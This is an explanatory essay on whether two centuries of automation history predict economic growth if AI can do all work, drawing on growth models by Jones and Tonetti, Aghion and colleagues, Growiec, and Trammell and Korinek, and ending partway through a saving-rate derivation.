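# Does the record of past automation still apply if machines can do all the work?

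## What does the record of past automation show, and what is the threshold argument?

Automation, the transfer of work from people to machines, has gone on since the Industrial Revolution. Over those roughly two centuries, the leading economies grew richer while most adults kept working for pay. Economists disagree about how useful this record is for predicting the effects of artificial intelligence. Some see AI as one more in a long line of machines and expect growth to continue much as before. Others accept the record but argue that it comes from a world in which machines could do only part of the work, so it is little help in predicting what happens when they can do all of it.

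### The basic terms

Economists who model automation divide work into tasks, which are single steps of production or research, such as tilling the soil. Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that people have always had to till, and that only the means have changed, from hand labour to an ox and plough to a tractor steered by GPS. A task counts as automated once a machine does it in place of a person. In the simplest version of the model, from Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, one unit of the task takes one unit of labour before automation and one unit of capital (machines, buildings, software) afterwards.

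The automated share, written f, is the fraction of tasks that machines do. Automation is partial while at least one essential task still needs a person, and full when no essential task does.

Two things are substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other, as with tea and coffee. They are complements when each is more useful with the other, as with a left shoe and a right shoe. A machine can be both to the same worker. A cash machine substitutes for a bank teller in paying out cash, but complements the teller in selling loans by freeing up time for it. Tasks are often complements too. A restaurant that cooks twice as fast serves no more dinners if its waiters can't carry any more plates. An essential task that limits total output no matter how well the others are done is called a weak link. Economists measure how easily one thing replaces another with the elasticity of substitution,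 sigma, which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers. If a café has 100 dollars left after paying for coffee and milk, and spends 60 of them on wages, its labour share is 60 percent. The other 40 percent, the capital share, goes to the owners of the oven and the premises.

Explosive growth means growth of roughly 20 to 30 percent a year or more, about ten times today's rate. At 2 percent a year, average income doubles in 35 years and rises by about four fifths in 30 years. At 25 percent, it would double about every three years and rise about 800-fold in 30 years.

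### Growth, wages and jobs

The Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that US growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years, enough to make the average person about twenty times richer. The blog Conversable Economist quotes his list of inventions from that period: electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors, personal computers, and the internet. Many of these changed the whole economy, and many also automated some research work through better instruments, but none visibly changed the long-run growth rate. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner's productivity has grown by a far smaller factor. By 1870, when this record begins, the Industrial Revolution had already raised growth well above its earlier rate, so the finding of steady growth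 applies only to the period since then.

Recent figures fit the same pattern. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in US businesses outside farming has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947. Growth slowed to 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, then returned to 2.2 percent after the end of 2019. This latest period includes the arrival of AI chatbots and coding tools, and so far it looks like a return to the average.

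For most of the twentieth century, the labour share was stable enough that economists treated its stability as a basic fact that any growth model should reproduce, and Aghion and colleagues still do. It has since fallen. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* puts it at 63.9 percent in early 2000, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. On another official measure, pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the same quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Automation is only one possible cause. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes of a decline that it says began decades ago.

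The labour share matters for wages because pay per hour equals output per hour times the labour share. When the share is constant, pay rises as fast as productivity, which is roughly how automation raised wages in the twentieth century. The fall in the share from 63.9 to 53.0 percent leaves pay about a sixth lower than it would be for the same output at the old share. Pay has kept rising, but more slowly than productivity. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose 2.1 percent and hourly pay rose 1.0 percent after inflation.

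The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025) observes that two hundred years of new technology have not produced ever-rising unemployment. If they had, a shrinking number of workers would now be doing fewer and fewer things. The economist James Bessen (2015) describes how new jobs replaced some of those lost. Desktop publishing eliminated typographers' jobs but created work for graphic designers. Automatic phone systems replaced switchboard operators, but firms hired more receptionists. As farm jobs disappeared, factories and services took on workers.

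Bessen's most striking case is weaving. During the nineteenth century power looms removed 98 percent of the labour in a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers went up. With a fiftieth of the labour in each yard, mills must sell fifty times as much cloth to keep the same number of weavers busy. Cheap cloth found that many buyers and more, and the skills the looms lacked, such as minding several of them at once, rose in value. (The count leaves out people who wove by hand at home, and some of the factories' gain was their loss.)

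### Bank tellers and cash machines

The bank teller is the standard modern example. Banks in the United States began installing cash machines in the 1970s and eventually put in more than 400,000. By Bessen's figures, the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. But a branch with fewer tellers is cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them, increasing the number of urban branches by 43 percent. Together, these changes left urban teller jobs only about 7 percent lower, even though the machines had taken over the most common part of the job. Over a longer period, the total number of tellers grew, from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School. Tellers also counted less cash and spent more of the day selling financial products to customers they knew.

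Many accounts stop there. *Vanguard Chief Economist*, by Schickling (2026), an economist at the investment firm Vanguard, adds that from about 2010 banking by phone removed the reason to visit a branch. The share of customers who banked mainly at a branch fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025. Banks closed 19 percent of their branches between 2014 and 2024, according to *Where's The Bank?* (Adams and Sherlund, 2025). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* gives 339,200 teller jobs in 2025, a little over half the 2010 figure, and projects a further fall of 13 percent by 2035.

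The cash machine automated one of the teller's tasks and left the teller worth employing for the others, while the phone automated nearly all of them. Jones, in the slides for a talk on his essay, makes the same distinction between radiologists, who do much besides reading scans and whose numbers and pay have risen, and Uber drivers, whose pay he expects to fall because AI can take over everything they do. Schickling finds the teller story reassuring because he thinks AI is still in its cash-machine phase and because even mobile banking created new jobs, including for cybersecurity analysts and payment engineers. This is a fair point, but it assumes that other work still needs people. Tellers can leave banking for other jobs, but they would have none to move to if machines could do every job better and more cheaply.

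Even where workers eventually benefited from automation, the gains could take longer than a working life to arrive. Factory wages stagnated for decades during the Industrial Revolution, and Bessen dates their rise to the point when technical skills and training became standardised. The median American graphic designer's pay changed little over thirty years, while the best designers did very well. The claim that machines complemented labour therefore applies to workers as a whole over the long run, and many individual weavers and typographers were worse off.

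### From the record to AI, and the threshold argument

Aghion and colleagues explicitly model AI as the latest form of automation, a process at least 200 years old. They consider this an advantage because it lets them use history to constrain the model. On this reasoning, if electricity and computers left growth at 2 percent, AI probably will too. Jones calls this scenario "business as usual" and adds a gloomier reading, in which the great inventions kept growth from slowing and AI is the next one needed to do so. He does not commit himself to this scenario, and he describes another in which AI does most thinking work, invents better robots, and raises growth a great deal.

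The threshold argument is a reply to the forecast. It grants the history and denies that the history covers the case in dispute:

1. In every economy so far, people have been essential to some tasks.
2. That is what kept growth steady. As machines took over more tasks, output came to depend on the tasks that still needed people.
3. Full automation would leave no task that needs a person.
4. So the record of past automation is no guide to growth under full automation.

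The first premise is the safest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) <br>

states it in general terms: human labour has always complemented machines, so that piling up more machines eventually runs into a shortage of people. The weavers fit this, with 2 percent of the old labour per yard still indispensable. So does a labour share of 53 percent, since firms would hardly spend that much on people they could do without.

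The threshold argument depends mostly on its second premise, which the record alone cannot establish. Growth would have been just as steady if something else had limited it, for instance if new ideas had become harder to find as fast as research tools improved. That limit might remain after machines took over the last human task, so whether the argument holds depends on why growth stayed steady during past automation.

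There are several reasons to doubt the third premise. Some essential tasks might stay human, because of law or because customers want a person. The argument also requires machines to do each task more cheaply than people, not just to be able to do it, or firms will go on hiring. And it is unclear whether automation has to be complete before growth departs from its past pattern. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, stresses that the last tasks to be automated are the final bottlenecks, and in simulations by Jones and Tonetti, growth explodes only once the last weak links are gone. Economists can study what happens to production and research when no task needs a person only through models, because no economy has reached that point.

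The threshold argument removes a reason to expect steady growth, but predicting an explosion would require a separate argument. It also doesn't change the forecast while automation stays partial, so the two camps can agree about the next decade and still disagree about what happens if machines can do all the work. The argument can be abused, since anyone can dismiss an inconvenient precedent by claiming that it no longer applies past some threshold. The question of when such a claim is justified is as much about evidence in general as about automation.

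### Three different thresholds

"Full automation" has at least three meanings in this debate, depending on which tasks f counts.

The widest version of the argument concerns the production of goods and services. Here f covers everything from mining ore to nursing, so reaching 1 takes capable robots as well as software. Past that point, machines could build more machines without human workers. This might lead to self-sustaining growth, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls an "industrial explosion".

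Research in general covers the tasks that produce new ideas in any field, including laboratory work and choosing what to study. Jones writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. An economy could automate all of its research and still need people to lay bricks, and it could also automate its factories without replacing its scientists.

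AI research is a small part of research, and much of it happens on computers, where researchers write code, run training experiments and read the results. If machines did all AI research, better AI might in turn produce better AI. A software intelligence explosion would occur if that loop kept accelerating while the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. It could in principle begin while people still worked as builders, nurses and chemists.

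People often support claims about one of these thresholds with arguments about another. Jones and Tonetti, drawing on Aghion and colleagues, report that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. That result does not directly apply to a company that has automated only its own AI research. The historical record is also uneven across the three thresholds. It is long and detailed for goods. For research, it shows partial automation, through instruments and computers, alongside steady growth. AI research is only decades old, and very little in two centuries of looms, tractors and cash machines resembles it.

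## Why did automation so far leave growth steady?

Supporters of the threshold argument say past growth stayed steady because some tasks still needed people. Economists arrived at this explanation because the simplest model of automation, in which growth speeds up as machines take over more of the work, had failed to match the record.

### A model that predicts faster growth

*Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) studies inventions that reduce the labour a task needs but increase the capital it needs. Zeira used them to explain differences between countries, since such inventions are profitable only where productivity is already high. Aghion and colleagues apply a simple version of his model to growth over time.

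In this version sigma equals 1, which means that each task takes a fixed share of spending however cheap it becomes. Suppose machines take over tasks that account for 5 percent of spending. The spending doesn't change, so 5 percent of national income moves from wages to the owners of the machines and stays there. If all tasks matter equally, the capital share simply equals the automated share, f. Long-run growth in income per person is then

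growth per person = g / (1 − capital share)

where g is the yearly improvement in technology. The division reflects a feedback loop. When technology improves by 1 percent, output rises by 1 percent, and savings out of the extra output pay for 1 percent more machines. With a capital share of one third, those machines add another third of a percent to output, which pays for still more machines, and the total comes to 1.5 percent. With a capital share of two thirds, the same improvement ends up adding 3 percent.

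Under the model, automation should have kept raising both the capital share and the growth rate, but for most of the twentieth century it raised neither. The later fall in the US labour share, from about 64 to 53 percent, doesn't resolve this mismatch. The formula implies that this fall should eventually raise growth by about a fifth, but productivity growth has so far only returned to its old average.

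### New tasks for people

One way to reconcile automation with steady growth is to let the list of tasks grow. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) built a model in which research can either automate existing tasks or create new ones that people do better than machines. Say there are 100 tasks and machines do 40 of them, so f, the automated share, is 40 percent. If machines take over ten more, f rises to 50 percent. If 25 new tasks for people then appear, machines do 50 tasks out of 125, and f returns to 40 percent. With f constant, even Zeira's formula gives steady growth and a steady capital share.

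The balance between research that automates tasks and research that invents new work for people partly maintains itself. Automation makes it cheaper to produce things with labour, which lowers the reward for automating the next task and raises the reward for inventing work that people can do. But if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, the same model ends with machines doing everything.

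The graphic designers and cybersecurity analysts in the previous section fit this account well. The falling labour share fits it only if automation has recently outpaced the creation of new tasks, which can happen in the model but doesn't have to.

### Cheap goods and Baumol's cost disease

The other fix is to change sigma. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while the share of slower-improving industries grows. This is known as Baumol's cost disease.

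Suppose people spend half their money on food and half on haircuts, and farm machinery halves the price of food. If sigma were 1, they would go on spending half their money on food. If sigma is 0.5, they buy more food than before but spend only 41 percent of their money on it, and the other 59 percent goes on haircuts. The next improvement in farming then does less for the economy as a whole, because it applies to a smaller part of spending. (Single goods can go the other way for a time, as cloth did when power looms made it cheap.)

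Aghion and colleagues put this into a model of automation by setting sigma below 1. Machine-made goods play the part of food, and the work that people still do plays the part of haircuts. Two forces then pull on the capital share. More automation raises it, as in Zeira's model. More capital per worker lowers it, because the things machines make get cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. In symbols,

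capital share / labour share = (f / (1 − f))^(1/sigma) × (capital per worker)^(−(1 − sigma)/sigma)

With sigma at 0.5, the ratio of capital income to labor income is the square of f/(1 − f), divided by capital per worker, where f is the share of tasks machines do. If machines do half the tasks and each worker has two units of capital, the ratio is one half, so capital gets a third of income. If capital per worker then doubles and nothing else changes, capital's share drops to 20 percent. To bring it back to a third, machines would have to do about 59 percent of tasks.

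### Almost everything automated, and growth still steady

One example in the chapter by Aghion and colleagues starts with no automation. Each year machines take over the same fraction of the tasks that people still do. With that fraction at 1 percent and sigma at 0.5, machines do half of all tasks after 70 years, three quarters after 140 years, and 95 percent after 300 years. The automated share approaches 100 percent but never reaches it.

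Growth still settles at 2 percent a year because a workforce of constant size concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks. Whenever the number of human tasks halves, each remaining task gets twice as many workers, and half as many tasks limit output. Each halving therefore roughly quadruples output per worker. This happens every 70 years, which works out at growth of 2 percent a year.

The capital share rises from zero and levels off at around one third. For a sigma of 0.5, the limit is the sum of the growth rate and the rate at which machines wear out, divided by the saving rate. With 2 percent growth, 5 percent wear and 20 percent saving, that is 7 divided by 20, or 35 percent. An economy that had automated 95 percent of its tasks would still pay about two thirds of its income to the people doing the other 5 percent, because their work would be scarce and essential, and therefore expensive. Tasks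 automated long ago would shrink as a share of spending, as farming has, and capital would keep its third only because machines kept taking over new tasks.

The example shows that growth can stay steady even with a great deal of automation, but it assumes that automation is the only technical progress, so a machine never gets better at a task it already does. Aghion and colleagues consider this too extreme, since machines do improve. When they also let technology improve by 2 percent a year, and choose the pace of automation that keeps the capital share constant, growth keeps rising. They get closer to recent American experience, with a high capital share and rather slow growth, by alternating thirty years of automation with thirty years of none. If automation is too fast relative to saving, the capital share can rise to 100 percent.

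Growth can stay steady while machines improve. If the improvement raises only the productivity of capital, it lowers capital's share of income, and automation can raise that share again by the same amount. Jones and Tonetti credit Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024) with showing that this balance can arise long before automation is nearly complete. Weak links alone don't produce steady growth, because automation also has to keep pace with the improvement of machines.

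### Is sigma really below 1?

Computers fit Baumol's pattern. Nothing else has become so cheap so fast, and computers are now everywhere. Yet according to figures that Jones and Tonetti present, the share of US business income spent on computers rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, firms would have devoted a growing share of their spending to it.

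Jones and Tonetti also draw on estimates of how easily firms swap capital for labour. This elasticity is about 0.3 in a survey of many studies and between 0.4 and 0.7 in recent papers. These numbers are upper limits on sigma, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, because they also include firms moving tasks from people to machines when wages rise. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 for sigma.

### Measuring the contribution of automation

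Jones and Tonetti's paper is the main attempt to test the weak-link account against data. The results below come from the 29 March 2026 version and cover American private business from 1950 to 2023, along with some individual industries.

Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Machines and workers can each improve at their own pace on every task, and a leftover term covers everything else, such as better products. The list is fixed even though nobody repaired computers in 1900. If every task is essential, adding a new one adds another task that could hold back production, so Jones and Tonetti treat most inventions as new procedures for old tasks.

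What they want to explain is total factor productivity, the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contribution of additional workers and machines. It grew by 1.2 percent a year. One might expect a jump in productivity whenever a machine replaces a worker, but in this model there is none. A firm replaces a worker who costs 200 dollars a day when a machine that does the same work comes down to 200 dollars a day, and on that day it saves nothing. The gain comes later, when the machine costs 140 dollars and the worker would still cost 200. Productivity growth therefore has two parts:

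productivity growth = (improvement of workers + other sources) + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of workers)

National accounts don't show how fast people or machines improve at individual tasks, so Jones and Tonetti need one assumption and one new measurement to work it out.

Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks machines take over use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks people keep. Automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which raises output per worker even if nobody gets better at any task, and the size of that effect depends on how much labour the automated tasks had used. To support the assumption, they cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people is often easy for machines and the reverse. Evolution made people good at walking and seeing but left them slow at arithmetic and chess. Tasks at which people are slow use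 a lot of labour, and on this view machines take over those tasks first. The assumption is plausible, but they do not test it. If machines had mostly taken over tasks that used little labour, the method would overstate automation's contribution.

Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of f "heroic". They considered hiring research assistants to comb through the history of each industry, but instead used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. They first asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks in an industry that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. They then asked what percentage of each task machines did in a given year, and took the simple average.

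For private business, the automated share comes out at 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines took over a fairly steady 1.7 percent or so of the remaining human tasks each year, much as in the example by Aghion and colleagues. The capital share in the same four years was 35, 33, 33 and 42 percent. Zeira's model fits these numbers badly. With sigma at 1, the capital share would have risen to 81 percent, and annual growth would have risen from 2 percent to about 7 percent.

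However, the comparison doesn't count against Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument. The list leaves out tasks that did not exist in 1950, so it can't show whether new work for people kept the overall automated share down.

### Fast machines and slow people

Output per worker, adjusted for changes in the labour share, grew by 2.3 percent a year. With sigma at 0.3, the concentration of workers on fewer tasks accounts for at least 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points. That leaves roughly −0.1 percent a year for the improvement of workers and all other sources combined, so almost all productivity growth must have come from machines. Jones and Tonetti divide that growth by the capital share and find that, on individual tasks, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. The gap was 9.5 points in the computer industry.

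Workers' measured ability to do tasks without machines hardly improved in seventy years, partly because the official data already remove the effect of more schooling. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today would be than one in 1950 at inverting a matrix by hand, and answer that it's probably not much.

They then ask what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950. In this thought experiment, machines keep improving at the same pace, but only on the tasks they already did. Because of Baumol's cost disease, the products of those tasks become so cheap that the capital share falls from 35 percent to almost nothing, and with it the benefit of any further improvement. Productivity growth would have been 87 percent lower, losing about 1 of its 1.2 percentage points. This gives some support to Jones's gloomier reading, in which the great inventions only kept growth from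 slowing.

The loss is smaller in other cases. It is 28 percent for farming, where capital already earned a large share of income, and between 20 and 57 percent for four industries where the freeze begins only in 1987. The experiment also assumes that inventors would have kept improving the same machines at the same rate, but they would probably have changed direction once they could no longer automate anything new.

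### How firm are the numbers?

The table below gives Jones and Tonetti's results for private business under different assumptions. The first row is an upper limit and the other two are lower limits.

| | sigma 0.1 | sigma 0.3 | sigma 0.5 | sigma 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' improvement plus other sources (% a year) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machines' lead over workers (points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
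| Growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 (%) | 57 | 87 | 134 | not given |

The finding holds up fairly well when sigma changes. Even when sigma is 0.1, freezing automation would have removed more than half of productivity growth. At 0.5, productivity would have fallen without new automation, which is hard to believe and perhaps a reason to prefer the lower values.

The last column, which assumes the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, is much more damaging. In that case, machines improved hardly any faster than workers, and nearly all growth came from workers and other sources. For the software industry, the machines' lead is −1.0, so the data would no longer show that machines improved faster than people. The paper leaves the lost growth blank in this column, but by its formula, a lead of 0.1 points would guarantee a loss of only about 3 percent.

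The rate would be half as high if the automated share had risen from 0.33 in 1950 to about 0.64 in 2023, instead of to 0.81. Two historians could easily disagree by that much about, for example, what percentage of the work of running a car factory machines do. The average also depends on how the list divides up the work, since three entries for painting count three times as much as one. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results, and they plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

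The headline figures have already changed a good deal. In their slides *Past Automation and Future AI* (January 2026), Jones and Tonetti set sigma at 0.5, which gave the lead of 6.2 points and the loss of 134 percent. At that sigma, halving the automation rate still left a loss of 45 percent. A lower sigma and a lower automation rate both shrink the same term in the calculation, so the March version is more sensitive to an error by ChatGPT than the January one. Balsinde's (2026) summary of their February talk, also titled *Past Automation and Future AI*, puts the contribution of automation at "around half". By July, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) was citing a sigma of 0.2, which would put the lead between 2.2 and 3.6 points.

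Using national accounts alone, without relying on ChatGPT, Jones and Tonetti calculate that the productivity of capital as a whole fell by 1.0 percent a year, while that of labour rose. Capital's productivity can fall even as machines get better if tasks are complements and automation spreads capital over more and more of them, leaving less for each. They credit the economist Alwyn Young with finding the same decline earlier, using a different measure of output. The case that automation worked through weak links is therefore stronger than any particular estimate of how much growth it produced.

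The historical accounting divides tasks into those done by people and those done by machines. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, finds this accounting very reasonable but points out that people and machines often do a task together, as when a weaver minds several looms. If machines make people better at the tasks they keep, workers' improvements are harder to separate from machines' improvements than the accounting requires.

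### Growth under continuing weak links

On the March figures, growth was steady over the past seventy years because the capital share and the machines' lead changed little. The capital share averaged about 35 percent and the machines' lead about 3.6 points, which multiply to roughly 1.3 points of productivity growth a year. The capital share held up because machines took over new tasks about as fast as their older products got cheap. The accounting doesn't explain why machines improved at the pace they did, so it doesn't rule out that ideas becoming harder to find also held growth back. The weak-link account explains why rapid progress in machines led to slow growth in the whole economy, which is only part of what the second premise of the threshold argument claims.

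The record also comes entirely from economies in which people did a substantial part of the work, about a fifth of the tasks even in 2023. Bayesian Investor objects that the industry data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect on them, and argues that sigma will stop mattering for this question once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. This is a forecast about AI and doesn't change the history, but the measurements do all show what happens when machines take over more tasks while the remaining ones still need people. Jones himself thinks that growth would speed up only after the vast majority of weak links had gone.

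Jones and Tonetti combine the same historical figures, for 1950 to 2023, with three assumptions about the future: people will always do 3 percent of tasks, the human share will shrink forever without reaching zero, or machines will eventually do everything. Those figures can't show which assumption is right, because the three differ over tasks that no machine has yet taken over.

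## What changes when no task in production needs a person?

*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) uses a very small model to compare two economies that differ only in whether machines can do the last human tasks. This comparison is the clearest way to see how those tasks affect an economy.

### One step closed to machines, or none

In Growiec's model, production requires two sub-tasks. The sub-tasks are complements (their elasticity of substitution, sigma, is below 1), but people and machines are substitutes within each one. "Machines" means programmable ones, such as computers and robots, and excludes lathes because they need an operator. The model takes the number of machines as given and shows what happens as it rises.

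Some invented numbers help. Imagine an economy of 100 workers that produces only medical care, which takes diagnosis and nursing. Sigma between the two is 0.5, and output is

output = 4 / (1/diagnosis + 1/nursing)

In both economies, 50 people diagnose and 50 people nurse when there are no machines, and output is 100. A machine diagnoses as well as a person. Machines can't nurse in the first economy, and in the second a machine nurses only a ninth as well as a person. The table sets the wage without machines at 100.

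| Machines | Machines can't nurse: output | wage | labour share | Machines can nurse: output | wage | labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 300 | 300 | 225 | 75% | 300 | 225 | 75% |
| 900 | 360 | 324 | 90% | 450 | 225 | 50% |
| 9,900 | 396 | 392 | 99% | 2,700 | 225 | 8% |

The first hundred machines replace people in diagnosis, and those people move into nursing. Each of these machines adds as much output as an extra worker, so output doubles while the wage stays the same and the labour share falls. Once everyone works in nursing, further machines make diagnosis plentiful and nursing scarce, which raises both the wage and the labour share.

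If machines can't nurse, this goes on for ever with smaller and smaller gains. The labour share approaches 100 percent, but output and the wage never exceed four times their starting level, because 100 people can only do so much nursing. Growiec calls this an "underdevelopment trap". Only a larger population or better nurses would raise this limit. Growth didn't stall in the example by Aghion and colleagues, because the human tasks there kept dwindling, while nursing in this economy never shrinks.

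If machines can nurse, the turn comes at 300. By then diagnosis is so plentiful that the next machine adds more by nursing badly than by diagnosing well. From that point on a nurse is worth exactly nine machines, however many machines there are, so the wage stops rising. Output now grows in step with the number of machines and has no ceiling. The labour share falls toward zero, although the workers are no worse off than they were at 300 machines. (If machines are slightly imperfect substitutes for people, wages keep rising, but more slowly than output.)

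The two economies are identical up to 300 machines. Even someone with perfect statistics on output, wages and the labour share for the whole history up to that point could not tell which economy it was. This illustrates the threshold argument and supports the claim that a record of partial automation can't settle what full automation would do. It also means that a falling labour share, like the recent American one, is weak evidence that the threshold is near, since the share falls in the early phase of both economies.

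Growiec's real-world illustration is less convincing than his model. Kodak employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, while Instagram began with fifteen and sold for over a billion dollars two years later. He treats sharing a picture as partly automated with Kodak and fully automated with Instagram. But people still take the pictures, and other firms employ people to build the phones. He makes a similar claim about Amazon and the bookseller Borders, but Amazon's warehouses employ many people. In both cases, automation removed much of the human work in one industry, but not all of it.

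The model also doesn't predict how fast output will grow. Growiec assumes that effective machine power grows at some steady rate, and output under full automation then grows at that same rate. The model shows why the ceiling disappears, but it needs a separate account of how fast machine power grows.

### Would new tasks restore the ceiling?

Growiec objects that Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, in which new work for people offsets automation, assumes that some tasks can never be automated and that every new task starts out as human work. The first objection is slightly overstated, since their 2018 model has a case in which machines end up doing everything. The second matters more, because if machines can do a new task as soon as someone invents it, the task creates no demand for labour.

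In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised September 2025) argue that machines with all of people's mental and physical abilities could also do any new tasks that people could do. Those abilities are finite, and every task a person can do, including one nobody has thought of yet, draws on some mix of them. But they warn that counting how many of today's listed tasks machines can do may make full automation look closer than it is, because new and often harder tasks keep appearing. Growiec concedes that if only people could invent new tasks, doing so would keep some of them in work.

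### How much can output rise below the threshold?

A ceiling on output could be just above today's level or thousands of times higher. Jones and Tonetti calculate it for the case where machines do some tasks for free and in unlimited amounts, while everything else stays the same.

The arithmetic is easiest when sigma is 0.5, because tasks then behave like the stages of a journey. Each adds some delay, and output is one divided by the total delay. Making a task free removes its delay. If all tasks matter equally and machines do 90 percent of them for free, a tenth of the delay is left and output rises tenfold. For any sigma below 1, with f as the share of tasks in production that machines do for free, the limit is

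output / original output = (1 / (1 − f))^(sigma / (1 − sigma))

With sigma at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's preferred value, the power is about 0.43. Free machines for 90 percent of tasks then multiply output by only 2.7.

In this formula, the workers from the automated tasks stay idle. If they move to the remaining tasks and are equally good at them, each of those tasks gets ten times as many people and output rises by another factor of ten, to 27 times the original. The exponent in the formula becomes 1/(1 − sigma), or about 1.43.

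Both calculations start with people spread evenly over all the tasks, but the American economy has not been like that for a long time. The last column of the table therefore starts from Jones and Tonetti's figures for 2023, when machines did 81 percent of tasks and capital earned 42 percent of income.

| Share of tasks machines do for free | Workers stay put | Freed workers move | Freed workers move, starting from 2023 |
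|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 3 times |
| 99% | 7 times | 720 times | 85 times |
| 99.9% | 19 times | 19,000 times | 2,300 times |
| 100% | no cap | no cap | no cap |

The numbers depend heavily on sigma. At 0.1, free machines for 99 percent of tasks would multiply output by only 1.7 if workers didn't move to the remaining tasks. At 0.5, they would multiply it by 100, or by 10,000 if the workers moved. The last column is also uncertain because it relies on the 81 percent figure, which came from ChatGPT. These are upper limits, since no real machine is free.

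Even so, the table shows that an economy can make large gains without crossing the threshold. The threshold determines only whether growth must eventually slow to the rate at which people improve. Suppose machines went from 81 to 99 percent of tasks within twenty years and did them all for free. Output per person would grow by about 25 percent a year for those twenty years, which counts as explosive, and would then almost stop growing. The economy would never have crossed the threshold, but people living through the boom would find that hard to tell until growth slowed.

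The gains can also be very small. Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if software, which makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, became free and unlimited. With sigma at 0.5, GDP would rise once, by about 2 percent. With sigma at 0.3, it would rise by less than 1 percent.

Their bolder case automates all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do from home on a computer. They assume this work earns half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. With sigma at 0.3, their formula gives 1.19 (they print 1.18), so unlimited cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. With sigma at 0.75, it would more than triple output.

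The 19 percent figure is for the case where the displaced office workers do nothing afterwards. If they all took up physical work and were as good at it as current workers, the gain would be about 48 percent, with the stock of ordinary machines unchanged. That is still modest for what would be the largest technical change in history. The calculation also holds technology outside the automated tasks fixed, but some of the free machine thinking would presumably go into research, which could improve that technology too.

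### Machines that build machines

When machines can do every task, they can also do all the tasks involved in making more machines. Trammell and Korinek take the simplest case, in which machines and people are perfect substitutes:

output = a × machines + b × workers

Here a is the amount one machine produces in a year, measured in machines. If a is 0.4, a machine produces enough in a year to pay for four tenths of another machine. Once machines vastly outnumber workers, the workers' part of the sum hardly matters, and the number of machines grows at

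growth = saving rate × a − rate of wear

Jones and Tonetti's simulations start from an economy that saves 20 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, and owns capital worth two and a half years of output. Output per unit of capital, a, is therefore 0.4, and the economy grows 3 percent a year. Total output already grows at that rate, including population growth, so crossing the threshold would not by itself make growth explode. Growth could even be slower if machines working alone produced less than machines do today with people's help.

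Full automation would change the reason for growth. Today growth continues only because technology keeps making scarce workers more productive. With full automation, the 3 percent growth would continue with no workers and no new technology. A one-off improvement in machines would also raise the growth rate permanently, because every machine would build its successors faster. Today such an improvement raises the level of output, after which growth returns to its old rate.

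If machines keep improving, growth keeps speeding up. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved by about 3.5 percent a year on the tasks they do, which doubles their productivity every twenty years. If that pace continued and saving stayed at 20 percent, output would grow by 6.5 percent a year at the start, 14.5 percent after twenty years and about 30 percent after forty. Trammell and Korinek expect inventors to shift from making workers more productive, which is more profitable while labour is scarce, to improving machines, which becomes more profitable once machines can do everything. Output in this model stays finite at every date, and faster acceleration would require research to speed up too.

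One objection is that people who are getting rich this fast might spend their income instead of saving it, and the number of machines would stop growing. Trammell and Korinek grant that the saving rate could move either way. Automation shifts income from wage earners to owners of capital, who on current evidence save more, but if most capital belonged to impatient retirees, the shift could reduce saving.

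Their reply is that the reward for saving rises along with the productivity of machines. A saver can buy a machine and keep what it makes, so the interest rate equals a, leaving wear aside. The standard model of saving then gives

growth of consumption = (interest rate − impatience) / eta

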